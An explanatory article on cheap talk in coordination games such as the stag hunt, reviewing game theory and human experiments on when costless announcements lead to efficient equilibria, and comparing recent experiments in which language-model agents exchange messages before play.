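# When natural-language cheap talk lets AI agents reach efficient equilibria

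## Games with better and worse equilibria, and talk before play

In game theory, cheap talk consists of messages that are free to send, bind no one, and can't be verified by the listener when they arrive. Two friends use it when they agree by phone where to eat. Cheap talk matters most in games with several stable outcomes, where everyone prefers the same outcome but the players may still end up in another. Economists developed much of the theory in the 1980s and 1990s and tested it on people in laboratories. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran the same kinds of game with language-model agents, which are large language models that read a game's rules and history and choose messages and actions. For both people and models, the main question is when cheap talk will move a group from the worse outcome to the better one. The answer depends first on why a group would be in the worse outcome at all.

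### The stag hunt

The standard example comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1754). A party of hunters can take a deer only if each stays at his post. If a hunter leaves to chase a passing hare, he is certain to eat, but his companions lose the deer. Farrell and Rabin's survey *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives a two-player version with payoffs that go back to the game theorist Robert Aumann. The first number in each cell is Artemis's payoff, and the second is Calliope's.

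| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium because each player gets 9, and Artemis would get 8 if she alone switched. Both hunting hare is another because each gets 7, and she would get 0 if she alone switched. In a third equilibrium both players randomise, but Crawford (2017) sets it aside as irrelevant to behaviour in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, a lecture that compares theory with experiments on people. Equilibria that all players rank in the same order are Pareto-ranked. The efficient equilibrium is the one that gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, which here is both hunting stag.

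The pair can miss the better equilibrium without either player making a mistake. Artemis may understand the game perfectly, and know that Calliope does too, and still hunt hare, because her best choice depends on what Calliope will do and the payoffs alone don't determine that. If she expects Calliope to hunt hare, her best reply is to hunt hare too. If Calliope expects the same of her, both get 7, and both have predicted correctly. Each can see that 9 is better than 7, but a player who tries for 9 alone gets nothing.

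Crawford reports that when people first play such a game in experiments, most hunt hare and only a few hunt stag. In the explanation he works through, a player who has no idea what the partner will do treats the two actions as equally likely. Stag is then worth 4.5 on average and hare 7.5, so that player hunts hare. A player who expects to meet someone like that also hunts hare, and further rounds of the same reasoning change nothing. With experience of similar games, almost everyone converges on some equilibrium, though not necessarily the good one.

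In a symmetric two-player, two-action game, the equilibrium that passes the even-odds test is called risk-dominant, meaning that its action is the better reply to a partner equally likely to choose either action. With Aumann's payoffs, the risk-dominant equilibrium is both hunting hare, while the efficient one is both hunting stag.

### How sure a player has to be

More generally, let *p* be the probability Artemis gives to Calliope hunting stag. Hunting stag is worth 9*p* to Artemis, and hunting hare is worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Stag is at least as good when 9*p* ≥ 7 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 7/8. The belief threshold, here 7/8, is the lowest probability of others playing their part of the efficient equilibrium at which playing one's own part is a best reply. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced the general form of this idea. An equilibrium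 is *p*-dominant if each player's action is a best reply to any belief that gives the others' equilibrium actions a probability of at least *p*.

In the table, Artemis gains 1 by hunting stag if her partner does too (9 instead of 8), but loses 7 if her partner hunts hare (0 instead of 7). The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, 7/(1 + 7). Hare is risk-dominant when the threshold is above one half, and stag is risk-dominant when it is below.

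Two games can both be called stag hunts and differ greatly in difficulty. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open-weight models play a version in which joint stag hunting gives each player 5 and joint hare hunting gives each 1. If one hunts hare while the other hunts stag, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. The gain from joining a stag hunter is 2 and the loss from hunting stag alone is 1, so the threshold is 1/3. A player with no idea what the partner will do should therefore hunt stag in this version, but should clearly hunt hare in Aumann's.

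The most important game for language models is a four-player stag hunt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), each agent gets 10 points if all four hunt stag. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and an agent that hunts stag gets 0 if anyone else hunts hare. If *q* is the probability that all three others hunt stag, hunting stag earns 10*q* points on average, so it is at least as good as hunting hare when *q* ≥ 0.3.

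*q* is the chance that all three other agents hunt stag. If an agent thinks each of them will do so independently with probability *r*, then *q* = *r*³, and *r* must be at least about 0.67 for *q* to reach 0.3. If *r* is only 0.5, *q* is one in eight, and hunting stag is worth an average of 1.25 points, compared with a certain 3. If the agent instead expects the other three to all make the same choice, perhaps because they have just seen the same words, it needs only a 0.3 chance that they will choose stag.

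A message changes an agent's action if it raises the agent's belief above this threshold. An agent that gives each of the others a 0.6 chance of hunting stag should hunt hare, because the expected payoff from stag is only 10 × 0.6³ = 2.16. If a message raises that chance to 0.7, the expected payoff rises to 3.43 and the agent should switch to stag. A message that raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.6 changes the agent's belief far more but doesn't change its action. So messages that have no visible effect on play may still have changed what the players believe.

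### What makes talk cheap

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, and later writers repeat these adjectives. Sobel (2007), in the survey *Signaling Games*, defines the first formally. Talk is costless when, holding fixed what the players know and do, no one's payoff depends on which message the sender chose. As Farrell and Rabin point out, messages still affect payoffs indirectly, because listeners respond to them and the responses change what everybody gets.

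Each adjective rules out a different and stronger way of being convincing.

A costly signal is persuasive because a pretender would find it too burdensome to send. In the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, able workers acquire education that less able workers would find too difficult to copy, so employers can infer ability from education. Brian Skyrms's chapter *Cheap Talk*, from *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), gives the example of an antelope, whose high vertical leap reliably signals that it can outrun a predator. Costs can also provide information about intentions. Sobel describes a result of Ben-Porath and Dekel in which giving a player the option to burn some of their own payoff before play, combined with a stricter notion of equilibrium, selects one equilibrium, even though nobody burns anything.

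A binding commitment changes the sender's payoffs, so the two players are no longer playing the game in the table. Suppose Artemis signs an enforceable contract to pay 8 points if she hunts hare. Hunting hare now leaves her with 0 at best and −1 at worst. Hunting stag is at least as good whatever Calliope does, so Calliope hardly needs to trust her.

Verifiable evidence is a message that the sender could not produce if it were false. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays at least this well by playing (though not that she plays no better, since she might be holding back). An announcement, a cheap-talk message about what the sender will do, is harder to back up because it concerns a future choice and the listener has to act before seeing it. Calliope can only ask whether Artemis would want to follow through if believed (a self-committing announcement) and whether Artemis would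 want to be believed only if she meant it (a self-signalling one).

### Rules, then messages, then actions

Researchers can add talk to any game by putting a messaging stage before it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which each agent learns any private information it has, all agents simultaneously send a message that everyone observes, and then they act. This is two-way talk, as opposed to one-way talk, where only one player sends a message. The stag hunt has no private information, so play starts with the messages. A strategy in the larger game consists of a message to send and an action for every combination of messages the player might receive. Adding talk doesn't change the payoffs or remove the bad equilibrium, since players can still ignore the messages and hunt hare.

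In Madmoun and Lahlou's messaging stage, a program runs the game and sends each language model a prompt containing its player number, the payoffs, the record of earlier rounds and the objective of maximising its own score. The model writes out its reasoning and then one word for the group. A second prompt lists the four words, and the model reasons again and chooses "Hunt Stag" or "Hunt Hare". The models answer in JSON, a structured text format that the program can parse, and the other players see the word but not the reasoning. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) reused the game and most of the wording for trials of five rounds. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 instead of the 0.7 used in the earlier experiment. If a model broke the format, they asked once more, and if it failed again, they left the round out of their statistics.

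The program calls the models one after another. To simulate simultaneous moves, Lorè and colleagues hold the first message until the second model has written its own, reveal both, and then collect each model's action without showing it to the other.

Small choices in the prompts affect what the experiments can establish. Madmoun and Lahlou name the stag hunt in their prompts, and a model may well know the game from its training text. Lorè and colleagues leave the name out and call the actions A and B. They also forbid the models to disclose their planned action, so the messages are cheap talk but not announcements in the sense above. When messages are allowed, Madmoun and Lahlou tell each agent to send a word that will help it coordinate with the others. Their prompt without messages has no such instruction, so some of the difference between play with and without talk could come from this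 hint. The threshold arithmetic covers a single round, but all three experiments repeat the game and show the models its history, so from the second round on, each message arrives with a record of what its sender did last time.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

Talk can help in a stag hunt because the outcome the players want to agree on is already an equilibrium, which is not the case in a prisoner's dilemma. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two business partners, Susan and Roberto, each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, the slacker gets 8 and the worker gets 5.

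Let *p* again be the chance that the partner works hard. High effort is worth 5 + 2*p* and low effort 6 + 2*p*. Low effort is better by 1 at every value of *p*, even *p* = 1, so no message can raise *p* enough to make high effort the better choice. Suppose Susan promises high effort and Roberto believes her. He still does best by slacking, and so does she. In a one-shot game, where the players play once and never meet again, the high effort she promises is not part of any equilibrium.

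The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma can look almost alike. Lorè and colleagues use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 for both. In their stag hunt, joint cooperation pays 5 and exploiting a cooperator pays 3, and swapping those two numbers turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Papers on language models report a "cooperation rate" for either game, which makes the two easier to confuse. A high rate in the stag hunt means that agents found the equilibrium they all prefer, whereas in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma it would mean that they acted against their own payoffs.

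The line between dilemmas and coordination games is less sharp for real people. Farrell and Rabin note that at moderate stakes people often play the dilemma as if it were a coordination game, wanting to cooperate if the other player does but not otherwise, and repetition can create cooperative equilibria that a single round lacks. Experiments still support sorting games by structure before asking how talk affects them. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich had people play three simple games with no information about their opponents, with cheap talk, or with a view of the opponent's previous action. Talk and observation both improved results, and which helped more varied systematically with the game. Coordination games also differ in whether their equilibria are Pareto-ranked. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to match but each prefers a different match,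 so the equilibria are not ranked. The equilibria are ranked in the weakest-link game, where each player pays for their own effort and the lowest effort in the group sets the reward.

"Efficient" here refers only to the players' payoffs. In Farrell and Rabin's example, one of two rival firms proposes, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the firms interact repeatedly and each will return to full production once the other cheats, restraint can be an equilibrium, and both firms prefer it to competing. Their customers pay a higher price, but the payoff table leaves out this loss because customers are not players. Antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices with each other, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally supports this policy.

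## When a statement of intended play is believable

Artemis tells Calliope, "I will hunt stag." With Aumann's payoffs, Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Artemis will too. Game theorists have disagreed since the late 1980s about whether a statement that doesn't itself change Artemis's payoffs can make Calliope that sure.

Farrell and Rabin begin with an easier case. Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a poor one. Meeting at a good restaurant is worth 3 to each of them, meeting at the poor one is worth 1, and eating apart is worth nothing or less. Susan says she is going to the second restaurant. She wants Roberto to believe this only if it is true, because he will go where he thinks she is going and she doesn't want to eat alone. Her announcement is therefore self-signalling. It is also self-committing, because once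 she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects to find him there and so has a reason to go.

An announcement is self-committing exactly when the announced action and the listener's best reply to it form a Nash equilibrium. The other test, self-signalling, depends on what a speaker who plans a different action wants the listener to do. In *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, Baliga and Morris (2002) define a whole game as self-signalling for a player if she always wants her partner to choose the best reply to the action she is going to take. A stag hunter always wants her partner to hunt stag, so a stag hunt is self-signalling if and only if a hare hunter prefers a partner who also hunts hare.

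In the prisoner's dilemma, Susan's promise of high effort is neither self-committing nor self-signaling, because she will slack whatever Roberto believes and still wants him to work hard. Farrell and Rabin conclude that a credible announcement must at least be self-committing. Game theorists disagree about announcements that are self-committing but not self-signaling.

### Aumann's objection

"I will hunt stag" is such an announcement. If Artemis is sure that Calliope believes her, she will keep her word, because she gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting hare. If she plans to hunt hare, she still wants Calliope to believe her, because she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and leaves her all the hares, but only 7 if Calliope hunts hare too. Artemis therefore wants to say "stag" whatever she plans, and Calliope learns nothing from hearing it. Robert Aumann made this argument in *Nash equilibria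 are not self-enforcing* (1990). Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes his conclusion that an agreement to play the efficient equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

Baliga and Morris explain that Artemis may plan to hunt hare, even though she could try to talk Calliope into hunting stag, because she doubts her words will have much effect. Suppose she thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability 1/4 if she says nothing and 1/2 if she promises to hunt stag. Even 1/2 is far below the threshold, so Artemis should hunt hare in either case. The promise still raises her expected payoff from 7.25 to 7.5, so she makes it and then breaks it. Calliope can foresee this, which gives her a reason to ignore the promise, and her doubt in turn justifies Artemis's pessimism.

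The high threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose Calliope thinks Artemis is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, and Artemis always says "stag" when planning to hunt stag. If Artemis also always says "stag" when planning to hunt hare, Calliope's belief that Artemis will hunt stag stays at 1/2. For the message to raise that belief to 7/8, Artemis can lie at most one time in seven when planning to hunt hare.

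The same problem arises wherever one person benefits from another's risky choice. In an example from Baliga and Morris, a bank depositor wants the other depositors to leave their money in whether or not he plans to withdraw his own, so his promise to leave his money in shouldn't reassure them. Aumann's argument also changed the game theorist John Harsanyi's mind. In 1988, he and Reinhard Selten had published a theory of equilibrium selection that gave priority to the efficient equilibrium. By 1995, Charness reports, Harsanyi had decided to use risk dominance alone.

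### Farrell's reply

Aumann's argument is easiest to accept if Artemis has already chosen her move when she speaks. Farrell found the argument compelling in that case in a 1988 article, *Communication, Coordination, and Nash Equilibrium*, which Charness also quotes. Farrell wrote that "matters are rather unclear" if the player chooses the message before the move.

If Artemis speaks before deciding what to hunt, she has no plan to conceal. Her choice then depends on how she thinks her announcement has affected Calliope. If she is at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will now hunt stag, she does best to hunt stag herself. On this view, the announcement works by giving Artemis a reason to do what she said, so it only needs to be self-committing. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's case but "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to get both hunters to hunt stag.

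The reply is incomplete because Artemis keeps her word only if she is confident that Calliope believes her, and Calliope believes her only if she expects Artemis to have that confidence. Both trust and distrust are therefore self-reinforcing. Charness calls both positions internally consistent and treats the choice between them as a question about behaviour.

### When each condition is needed

Later theorists made progress by specifying why a speaker might not follow through. In an example from Baliga and Morris, the speaker has a private reason. Two firms decide whether to invest in a new technology, which returns 100 to each firm if both invest and nothing otherwise. Firm 2's cost is 90. Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. If its cost is 110, firm 1 never invests. Firm 2 gains 10 if both invest and loses 90 if it invests alone,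 so it must believe that firm 1 will invest with probability at least 9/10. Without talk, that probability is at most 4/5, so neither firm invests.

Now suppose firm 1 can announce its cost. The result depends on a small side effect that each firm's investment has on the other. If the side effect is a loss of 1, perhaps because a partner's new software is a nuisance to deal with, a high-cost firm 1 prefers that firm 2 not invest, so it admits its high cost. Firm 2 can then believe an announcement of low cost, and both firms invest. If the side effect is a gain of 1, a high-cost firm 1 wants firm 2 to invest, so it claims to have a low cost. Firm 2 can no longer believe the announcement, and again neither firm invests. The firms therefore invest jointly only in the first case, even though joint investment is worth 9 to each low-cost firm in that case and 11 in the second.

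Baliga and Morris prove a general version for a speaker with private information and a listener with two actions. If the speaker always prefers the listener to take the same action, whatever her information and whatever she does herself, talk conveys no information in any equilibrium. They also prove that truthful announcements are an equilibrium if the game is self-signalling and, whatever the speaker's information, the players then play an equilibrium in which she takes the action she would most like to be able to commit to. The negative result can fail when both players have private costs and both send messages. In one of their examples of this kind, some information gets through despite the positive side effects.

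Self-signalling is therefore needed when there is a real chance that the speaker's own payoffs would make her choose the safe action whatever the other player does. In Aumann's game, both players know all the payoffs, and neither player has payoffs like that. The predicted effect of talk in that game depends on what theorists assume about how people use language.

In *Language and Coordination Games*, Lo (2007) assumes that a listener may ignore a message or take it literally, but won't do the opposite of what it suggests. She then repeatedly deletes strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In the battle of the sexes, a speaker who is going to the club has no reason to say "opera", since this could only send her partner to the wrong place. Once Lo deletes that strategy, the listener should take the speaker literally, and the pair reaches the speaker's favourite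 equilibrium. In a game with Aumann's problem, the speaker says "invest" whether or not she will, and the deletions stop there, leaving every outcome possible. So without self-signalling, one-way talk may work but isn't guaranteed to.

*Believing When Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2020) helps the speaker more by assuming that the listener believes her whenever every message in the language she has chosen could be both true and believed. If she speaks before anyone moves in Aumann's game, "stag" and "hare" both meet this condition, because she would carry out either one if her partner believed it. She says "stag", and both hunt stag. If she has already moved in secret, the messages fail the condition, because a speaker who has chosen hare gains by saying "stag". Talk then rules out none of the equilibria. This result agrees with Farrell's distinction, but the model assumes the listener's trust,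 and only experiments can establish whether real listeners are so trusting.

### People playing Aumann's game

Charness tested both orders in an experiment with 252 people in Barcelona. Participants played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each pair, one person marked a form that read "I intend to play" A or B, the partner read it, and both then chose. B meant hunting stag. Joint stag hunting paid 90 pesetas each, joint hare hunting paid 70, and a hare hunter whose partner hunted stag got 80. A lone stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0 in three versions of the game, which put the threshold at 2/3, 6/7 or 7/8 respectively. The last version is Aumann's game with every payoff multiplied by ten. In all three, a hare hunter earned 10 more if the partner hunted stag, so none was self-signalling.

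Without messages, both players hunted stag 16% of the time. With messages, they did so 86% of the time, and the three versions differed by only four percentage points. Senders announced stag in 95% of cases, and 94% of those senders then hunted it. In Aumann's own version, 79 of the 89 senders who announced stag hunted it, or 89%, which is barely above the 87.5% needed to make hunting stag worthwhile for receivers.

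Charness used a prisoner's dilemma to test whether people simply felt bound by a written statement. Senders announced cooperation 71 times out of 90 but then cooperated on only 7 of those 71 occasions, so they were willing to break a written promise when the payoffs favoured doing so.

Charness reversed the order by having senders record their action before they wrote the message, and made sure receivers knew this. The payoffs were the same as in the version with a threshold of 6/7. Joint stag hunting fell from 88% when the message came first to 38%. Of the 85 senders who had already chosen stag, 84 said so, but 63 of the 95 who had chosen hare also said "stag". A "stag" message was therefore true only 57% of the time, which is below the 6/7 threshold and too low to act on. This is close to the behaviour Aumann described, though about a third of the hare hunters were honest.

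The six groups in this treatment varied widely around the average. Two hunted stag almost throughout, two soon switched to hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. When Charness counted each group as a single observation, the results differed from those when the message came first, but he could not distinguish them from those with no message. With so few groups, the size of the effect is uncertain.

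Clark, Kay and Sefton reached a conclusion much closer to Aumann's in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (working paper 1997, journal article 2001). They compared two games at the University of Manchester. In both, hunting stag together paid 1,000 points and hunting stag alone paid nothing. In the first game, hunting hare always paid 800, so a hare hunter had no reason to care what the partner did. In the second, hunting hare paid 900 against a stag hunter and 700 against another hare hunter, which gave hare hunters a reason to mislead their partners. In each of ten rounds, players faced a new opponent, announced their intentions simultaneously by computer, and then chose.

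Without talk, both players hunted stag in 2% of outcomes in the first game and 5.5% in the second. Talk raised this to 70% in the first game but only to 18.5% in the second. People announced stag about equally often in the two games. When both players announced it, both then hunted stag 137 of 148 times in the first game and 32 of 130 times in the second.

The two games also have different thresholds, 0.8 and 0.875, so comparing them doesn't isolate self-signalling. But a gap this small seems unlikely to explain the collapse, given that Charness moved the threshold from 2/3 to 7/8 with no clear effect.

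Charness later ran both Manchester payoff tables in Barcelona with his one-way written messages, and the ranking reversed. Both players hunted stag 84% of the time in the game where hare hunters had a reason to mislead, and 72% of the time in the game where they had none. When hare hunters had nothing to gain from lying, 20 of the 23 senders who hunted hare had announced it, but when they did, all 13 had said "stag".

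In that last game all 120 messages were "stag", so receivers couldn't use them to tell senders apart. Even so, 107 of the 120 senders hunted stag, a far higher share than Charness saw in any of his games without messages. The most natural explanation is Farrell's, that making the announcement changed what senders wanted to do. It is unclear why the Manchester students behaved so differently. Charness mentions three possible reasons without choosing between them: they all announced at once, they used computers instead of paper, and they may have had different expectations of each other.

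Clark and colleagues also tried a game that passes the self-signalling test. Joint hare hunting paid 900, and a hare hunter whose partner hunted stag got only 700. Announcements were mostly honest, but only about half were for stag, and play settled on hare. When both players announced hare, they followed through 21 times out of 22. Participants used credible talk to secure the inferior equilibrium, which already paid 900 of a possible 1,000 points. Self-signalling helps a listener believe an announcement of stag, but the speaker still needs a reason to make one. Based on how participants responded to messages, Clark and colleagues calculated that announcing stag would have been the better policy only if joint hare hunting had paid less than about 850.

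*Coordination in games with incomplete information* (McDaniel, 2011) reports an experiment at Appalachian State University on credibility and risk when only one player in a pair knew which game they were playing. The players decided whether to enter a market. Depending on demand, their payoffs formed either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in which staying out was the risky, cooperative action. The informed player could announce an intention, while the other knew only which game was 70% likely. Pairs stayed together for 16 rounds and swapped roles every four rounds.

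In one treatment, the stag hunt paid 4 if both players stayed out, 2 if both entered, 3 to a lone entrant and 0 to a player who stayed out alone. In the other, a lone entrant got 1 instead of 3. McDaniel found that talk benefited the informed player only in the second treatment, where the risk was lower. But lowering that payoff both cut the threshold from 2/3 to 2/5 and made the stag hunt self-signalling, because a player who planned to enter now preferred that the partner enter too. Either change could have made talk more useful. The possible prisoner's dilemma further complicates the comparison, because in that game an informed player who is about to enter always wants the partner to stay out.

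Jiménez-Jiménez and Rodero Cosano (2021), in *Experimental cheap talk games*, came closer to separating what people say from whether they stick to it. Two players each picked a number from 0 to 100, and the lower number won a prize. The experimenters varied whether the prize was fixed or equal to the winning number, and whether tied players each got the whole prize or half of it. One player could send the message "We should choose the number" followed by a figure. How the prize was set explained what people proposed. Whether they kept to credible proposals depended on the rule for ties, which determined whether matching was an equilibrium. Charness's data have the same pattern. Most senders announced the cooperative action in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but they usually carried it out only in the stag hunt, where it was self-committing.

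### The games language models have played

The table classifies the main stag hunts that researchers have given to language models, with two of the games above for comparison. Payoffs appear in the order joint stag, hare against stag, joint hare, and stag alone.

| Game | Payoffs | Belief threshold | Hare hunter's payoff if partner hunts stag / hare | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's example | 9, 8, 7, 0 | 7/8 | 8 / 7 | No |
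| McDaniel, riskier stag hunt (people) | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 2/3 | 3 / 2 | No |
| Lorè and colleagues (models) | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 3 / 1 | No |
| Madmoun and Lahlou; El Mir and colleagues (models, four players) | 10, 3, 3, 0 | 0.3 that all three others hunt stag | 3 / 3 | Borderline: a hare hunter is indifferent |

Aumann's objection applies to the payoffs that Lorè and colleagues used, because a hare hunter gains 2 if the partner hunts stag. But it matters much less there than in his example, because stag is the better choice when the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Good results in this game would therefore be weak evidence that agents can make a suspect announcement believable.

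The objection mostly does not apply to the four-player game. A hare hunter there earns the same whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by lying, though it gains nothing by being honest either. Hare also pays a fixed amount in the first Manchester game, where people who had agreed on stag nearly always hunted it. If language models also keep such agreements, that is no evidence that they would keep them when a hare hunter gains from lying.

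The prompts may matter as much as the payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou ask each model to consider which word would signal its intent and "convince others to coordinate with me for my benefit". An agent that plans to hunt hare could respond to this by saying something encouraging, even though it has nothing to gain. The order of decisions is also less clear than in Charness's experiment. The program collects the word before the action, as Farrell's reply requires, but the model reasons before it writes the word and may choose its action then. If so, its message comes after its decision, as in the case where Farrell thought Aumann was right.

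No experiment with language models appears to have varied self-signalling by itself. Lorè and colleagues compare four games by assigning the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different orders, but in all four an agent that plays B is better off if its partner plays A. Their design does vary self-commitment, since an announcement of A is self-committing in every game except the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including a standard and a "risky" stag hunt. The stag hunt prompts contained the rules, the history and a request for an action, so the agents saw no announcements of intended play.

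The side effect in Baliga and Morris's example suggests how to run the missing test. In a stag hunt with payoffs 7, 5, 6 and 0, in the table's order, a hare hunter gets 5 if the partner hunts stag and 6 if the partner hunts hare, so the game is self-signalling. Adding 2 to a player's payoff whenever the partner hunts stag gives a second game with payoffs 9, 7, 6 and 0. The threshold is still 3/4, because the bonus doesn't depend on the player's own action. But a hare hunter now gets 7 if the partner hunts stag and 6 otherwise, so the second game is not self-signalling. Joint stag hunting also has a higher payoff in the second game. If agents still trusted announcements less in that game, it would be strong evidence for Aumann's explanation.

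## Why players listen to costless messages at all

Suppose Calliope will hunt hare whatever Artemis tells her. Artemis's words can't change Calliope's choice, so she may as well choose them at random and hunt hare too. If Artemis's words are unrelated to her plans, Calliope is right to ignore them. Neither can do better by changing only her own behaviour. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and nobody acts on them.

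Farrell and Rabin point out that a babbling equilibrium always exists, even when nobody has a reason to lie. In their example, a company wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally knows her ability and wants the same match. If she reports it truthfully and the company believes her, she gets the right job. But the company could ignore her and give her the undemanding job, which is the better choice if it thinks high and low ability are equally likely. Sally then has no reason to choose her words carefully. Equilibrium also doesn't determine what words mean. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the company knew the code.

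Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, explain why adding talk never removes an equilibrium. If everyone else ignores all messages and plays an equilibrium of the original game, the remaining player can do no better than send random messages and play their part in that equilibrium. Both players hunting hare therefore remains an equilibrium in Aumann's game after any amount of conversation. To show that talk helps, theorists have had to add assumptions about what words mean, how successful behaviour spreads, how much people dislike lying, or how far ahead they think.

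### A language both players already know

Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium in Sally's case "absurd", because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of words. A listener then asks why the speaker would want her to believe the message, and believes it if she finds no reason for doubt. Under what they call the rich-language assumption, she understands the message even if she doesn't believe it. Babbling therefore fails in Sally's case, because the company understands "my ability is high" and Sally has no reason to say it falsely.

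The same assumption can also rule out an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything. In another example, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and she would earn most if the company hired her as a manager to choose between them. In one equilibrium, she reveals the right task before she is hired. This equilibrium requires the company to interpret everything she might say, even a refusal to answer, as naming one of the tasks. It fails if she can say "I won't tell you" in English and be understood.

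In the stag hunt, a common language lets Calliope understand "I will hunt stag", but it doesn't resolve Aumann's objection.

In *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin (1994) proved that if players talk for long enough and then play an equilibrium, each gets at least the payoff of their own worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. In a battle of the sexes where a match gives one player 2 and the other 1, each is guaranteed at least 1. Farrell and Rabin explain that a player can do no worse than to give up and tell the other to choose. The players may still waste much of the gain from matching by arguing over where to match. Rabin rejected the claims that talk always leads to a Nash equilibrium and that any equilibrium it leads to is efficient.

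In Aumann's game only one equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, so Rabin's guarantee is the full 9 for each player. This doesn't prove that talk works, because the guarantee depends on the point in dispute. As Kim and Sobel note, Rabin and others in this tradition assume that players believe the literal meaning of a message unless they have strategic reasons to doubt it. Aumann objects that players in this game do have such reasons.

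Heller and Kuzmics (2020) get a stronger result for coordination games in which each player's preferences are private. They consider only equilibria that are renegotiation-proof, roughly meaning that the players could not talk each other into something both prefer. In these equilibria, players always match, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. They reveal which outcome they prefer but not how strongly. This result also assumes that players can agree on improvements.

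### The secret handshake

Efficient play can also emerge among players who start with no common language and adopt whatever behavior earns more. A large population might meet in random pairs to play Aumann's game, with everyone hunting hare and getting 7. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, introduced newcomers who send a costless signal that nobody else uses. They hunt stag if their partner sends it too, and otherwise hunt hare. A newcomer gets 7 against an established player and 9 against another newcomer. If newcomers make up a share *s* of the population, they average 7 + 2*s* while everyone else still gets 7, so their behavior spreads however few they are at first.

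The signal lets newcomers avoid the risk that makes the belief threshold so high. A newcomer hunts stag only with a partner who has just sent the signal, and at first only other newcomers send it.

Impostors who send the signal and then hunt hare could spoil this. While they are rare, they do worse than newcomers, because they get 8 from a newcomer who hunts stag, while newcomers get 9 from each other. But a newcomer who hunts stag with an impostor gets 0, so stag remains the better reply to the signal only while at least seven in eight of those who send it hunt stag, the same threshold as before. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even the first impostor does better than the newcomers. Robson found that newcomers could therefore reach the better outcome there only temporarily.

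In Kim and Sobel's process, members of a finite population change strategy one at a time, with no need for a group of newcomers to arrive with the same signal. A member may switch only to a strategy that does at least as well against the current population. Suppose everyone hunts hare and nobody ever says a certain word. How a player would respond to that word then doesn't affect their payoff, so these responses can drift. Eventually everyone might be ready to respond to the word by hunting stag. The first player to say it and hunt stag then gets 9 instead of 7, and others follow.

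Kim and Sobel prove that, if players have at least two messages, the population reaches the efficient payoff with probability one in every two-player game with common interests, in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other. Aumann's stag hunt is one such game. Once the population reaches the efficient payoff, it stays there. But Kim and Sobel expect the process to be slow, because the path in their proof requires one side of the population to change while the other, by chance, stays the same. They don't estimate how long this would take.

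Without common interests, the process doesn't settle. In the prisoner's dilemma, drift can lead one side to answer an unused word with cooperation. The other side then exploits this response, and cooperation collapses until the next round of drift. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, saw similar cycles in simulations of a donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. Their agents followed one of eight fixed rules for signalling and cooperating, and usually copied successful neighbours. On regular networks, cooperation peaked when agents switched to a random rule about once in a thousand updates. When everyone could meet everyone, cooperation failed without random switching, and adding it barely helped.

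The handshake depends on having an unused message. Heller (2014), a comment on *Language, meaning and games* (Demichelis and Weibull, 2008), gives an example without one. Two players choose among three actions. They get 3 each if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, 1 if both choose C and nothing if their actions differ. Suppose there are four messages, everyone sends each equally often, and two players choose C if they sent the same message and B otherwise. The average payoff is 1.75, well short of 3.

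Suppose a few newcomers always send the first message and choose A when they hear it back. A quarter of the established players they meet send that message by chance and then choose C, which leaves the newcomers with nothing in those encounters. The newcomers average 1.5 against the established players, who average 1.75 against each other. The newcomers do better only if they make up more than a seventh of the population, so a small group dies out.

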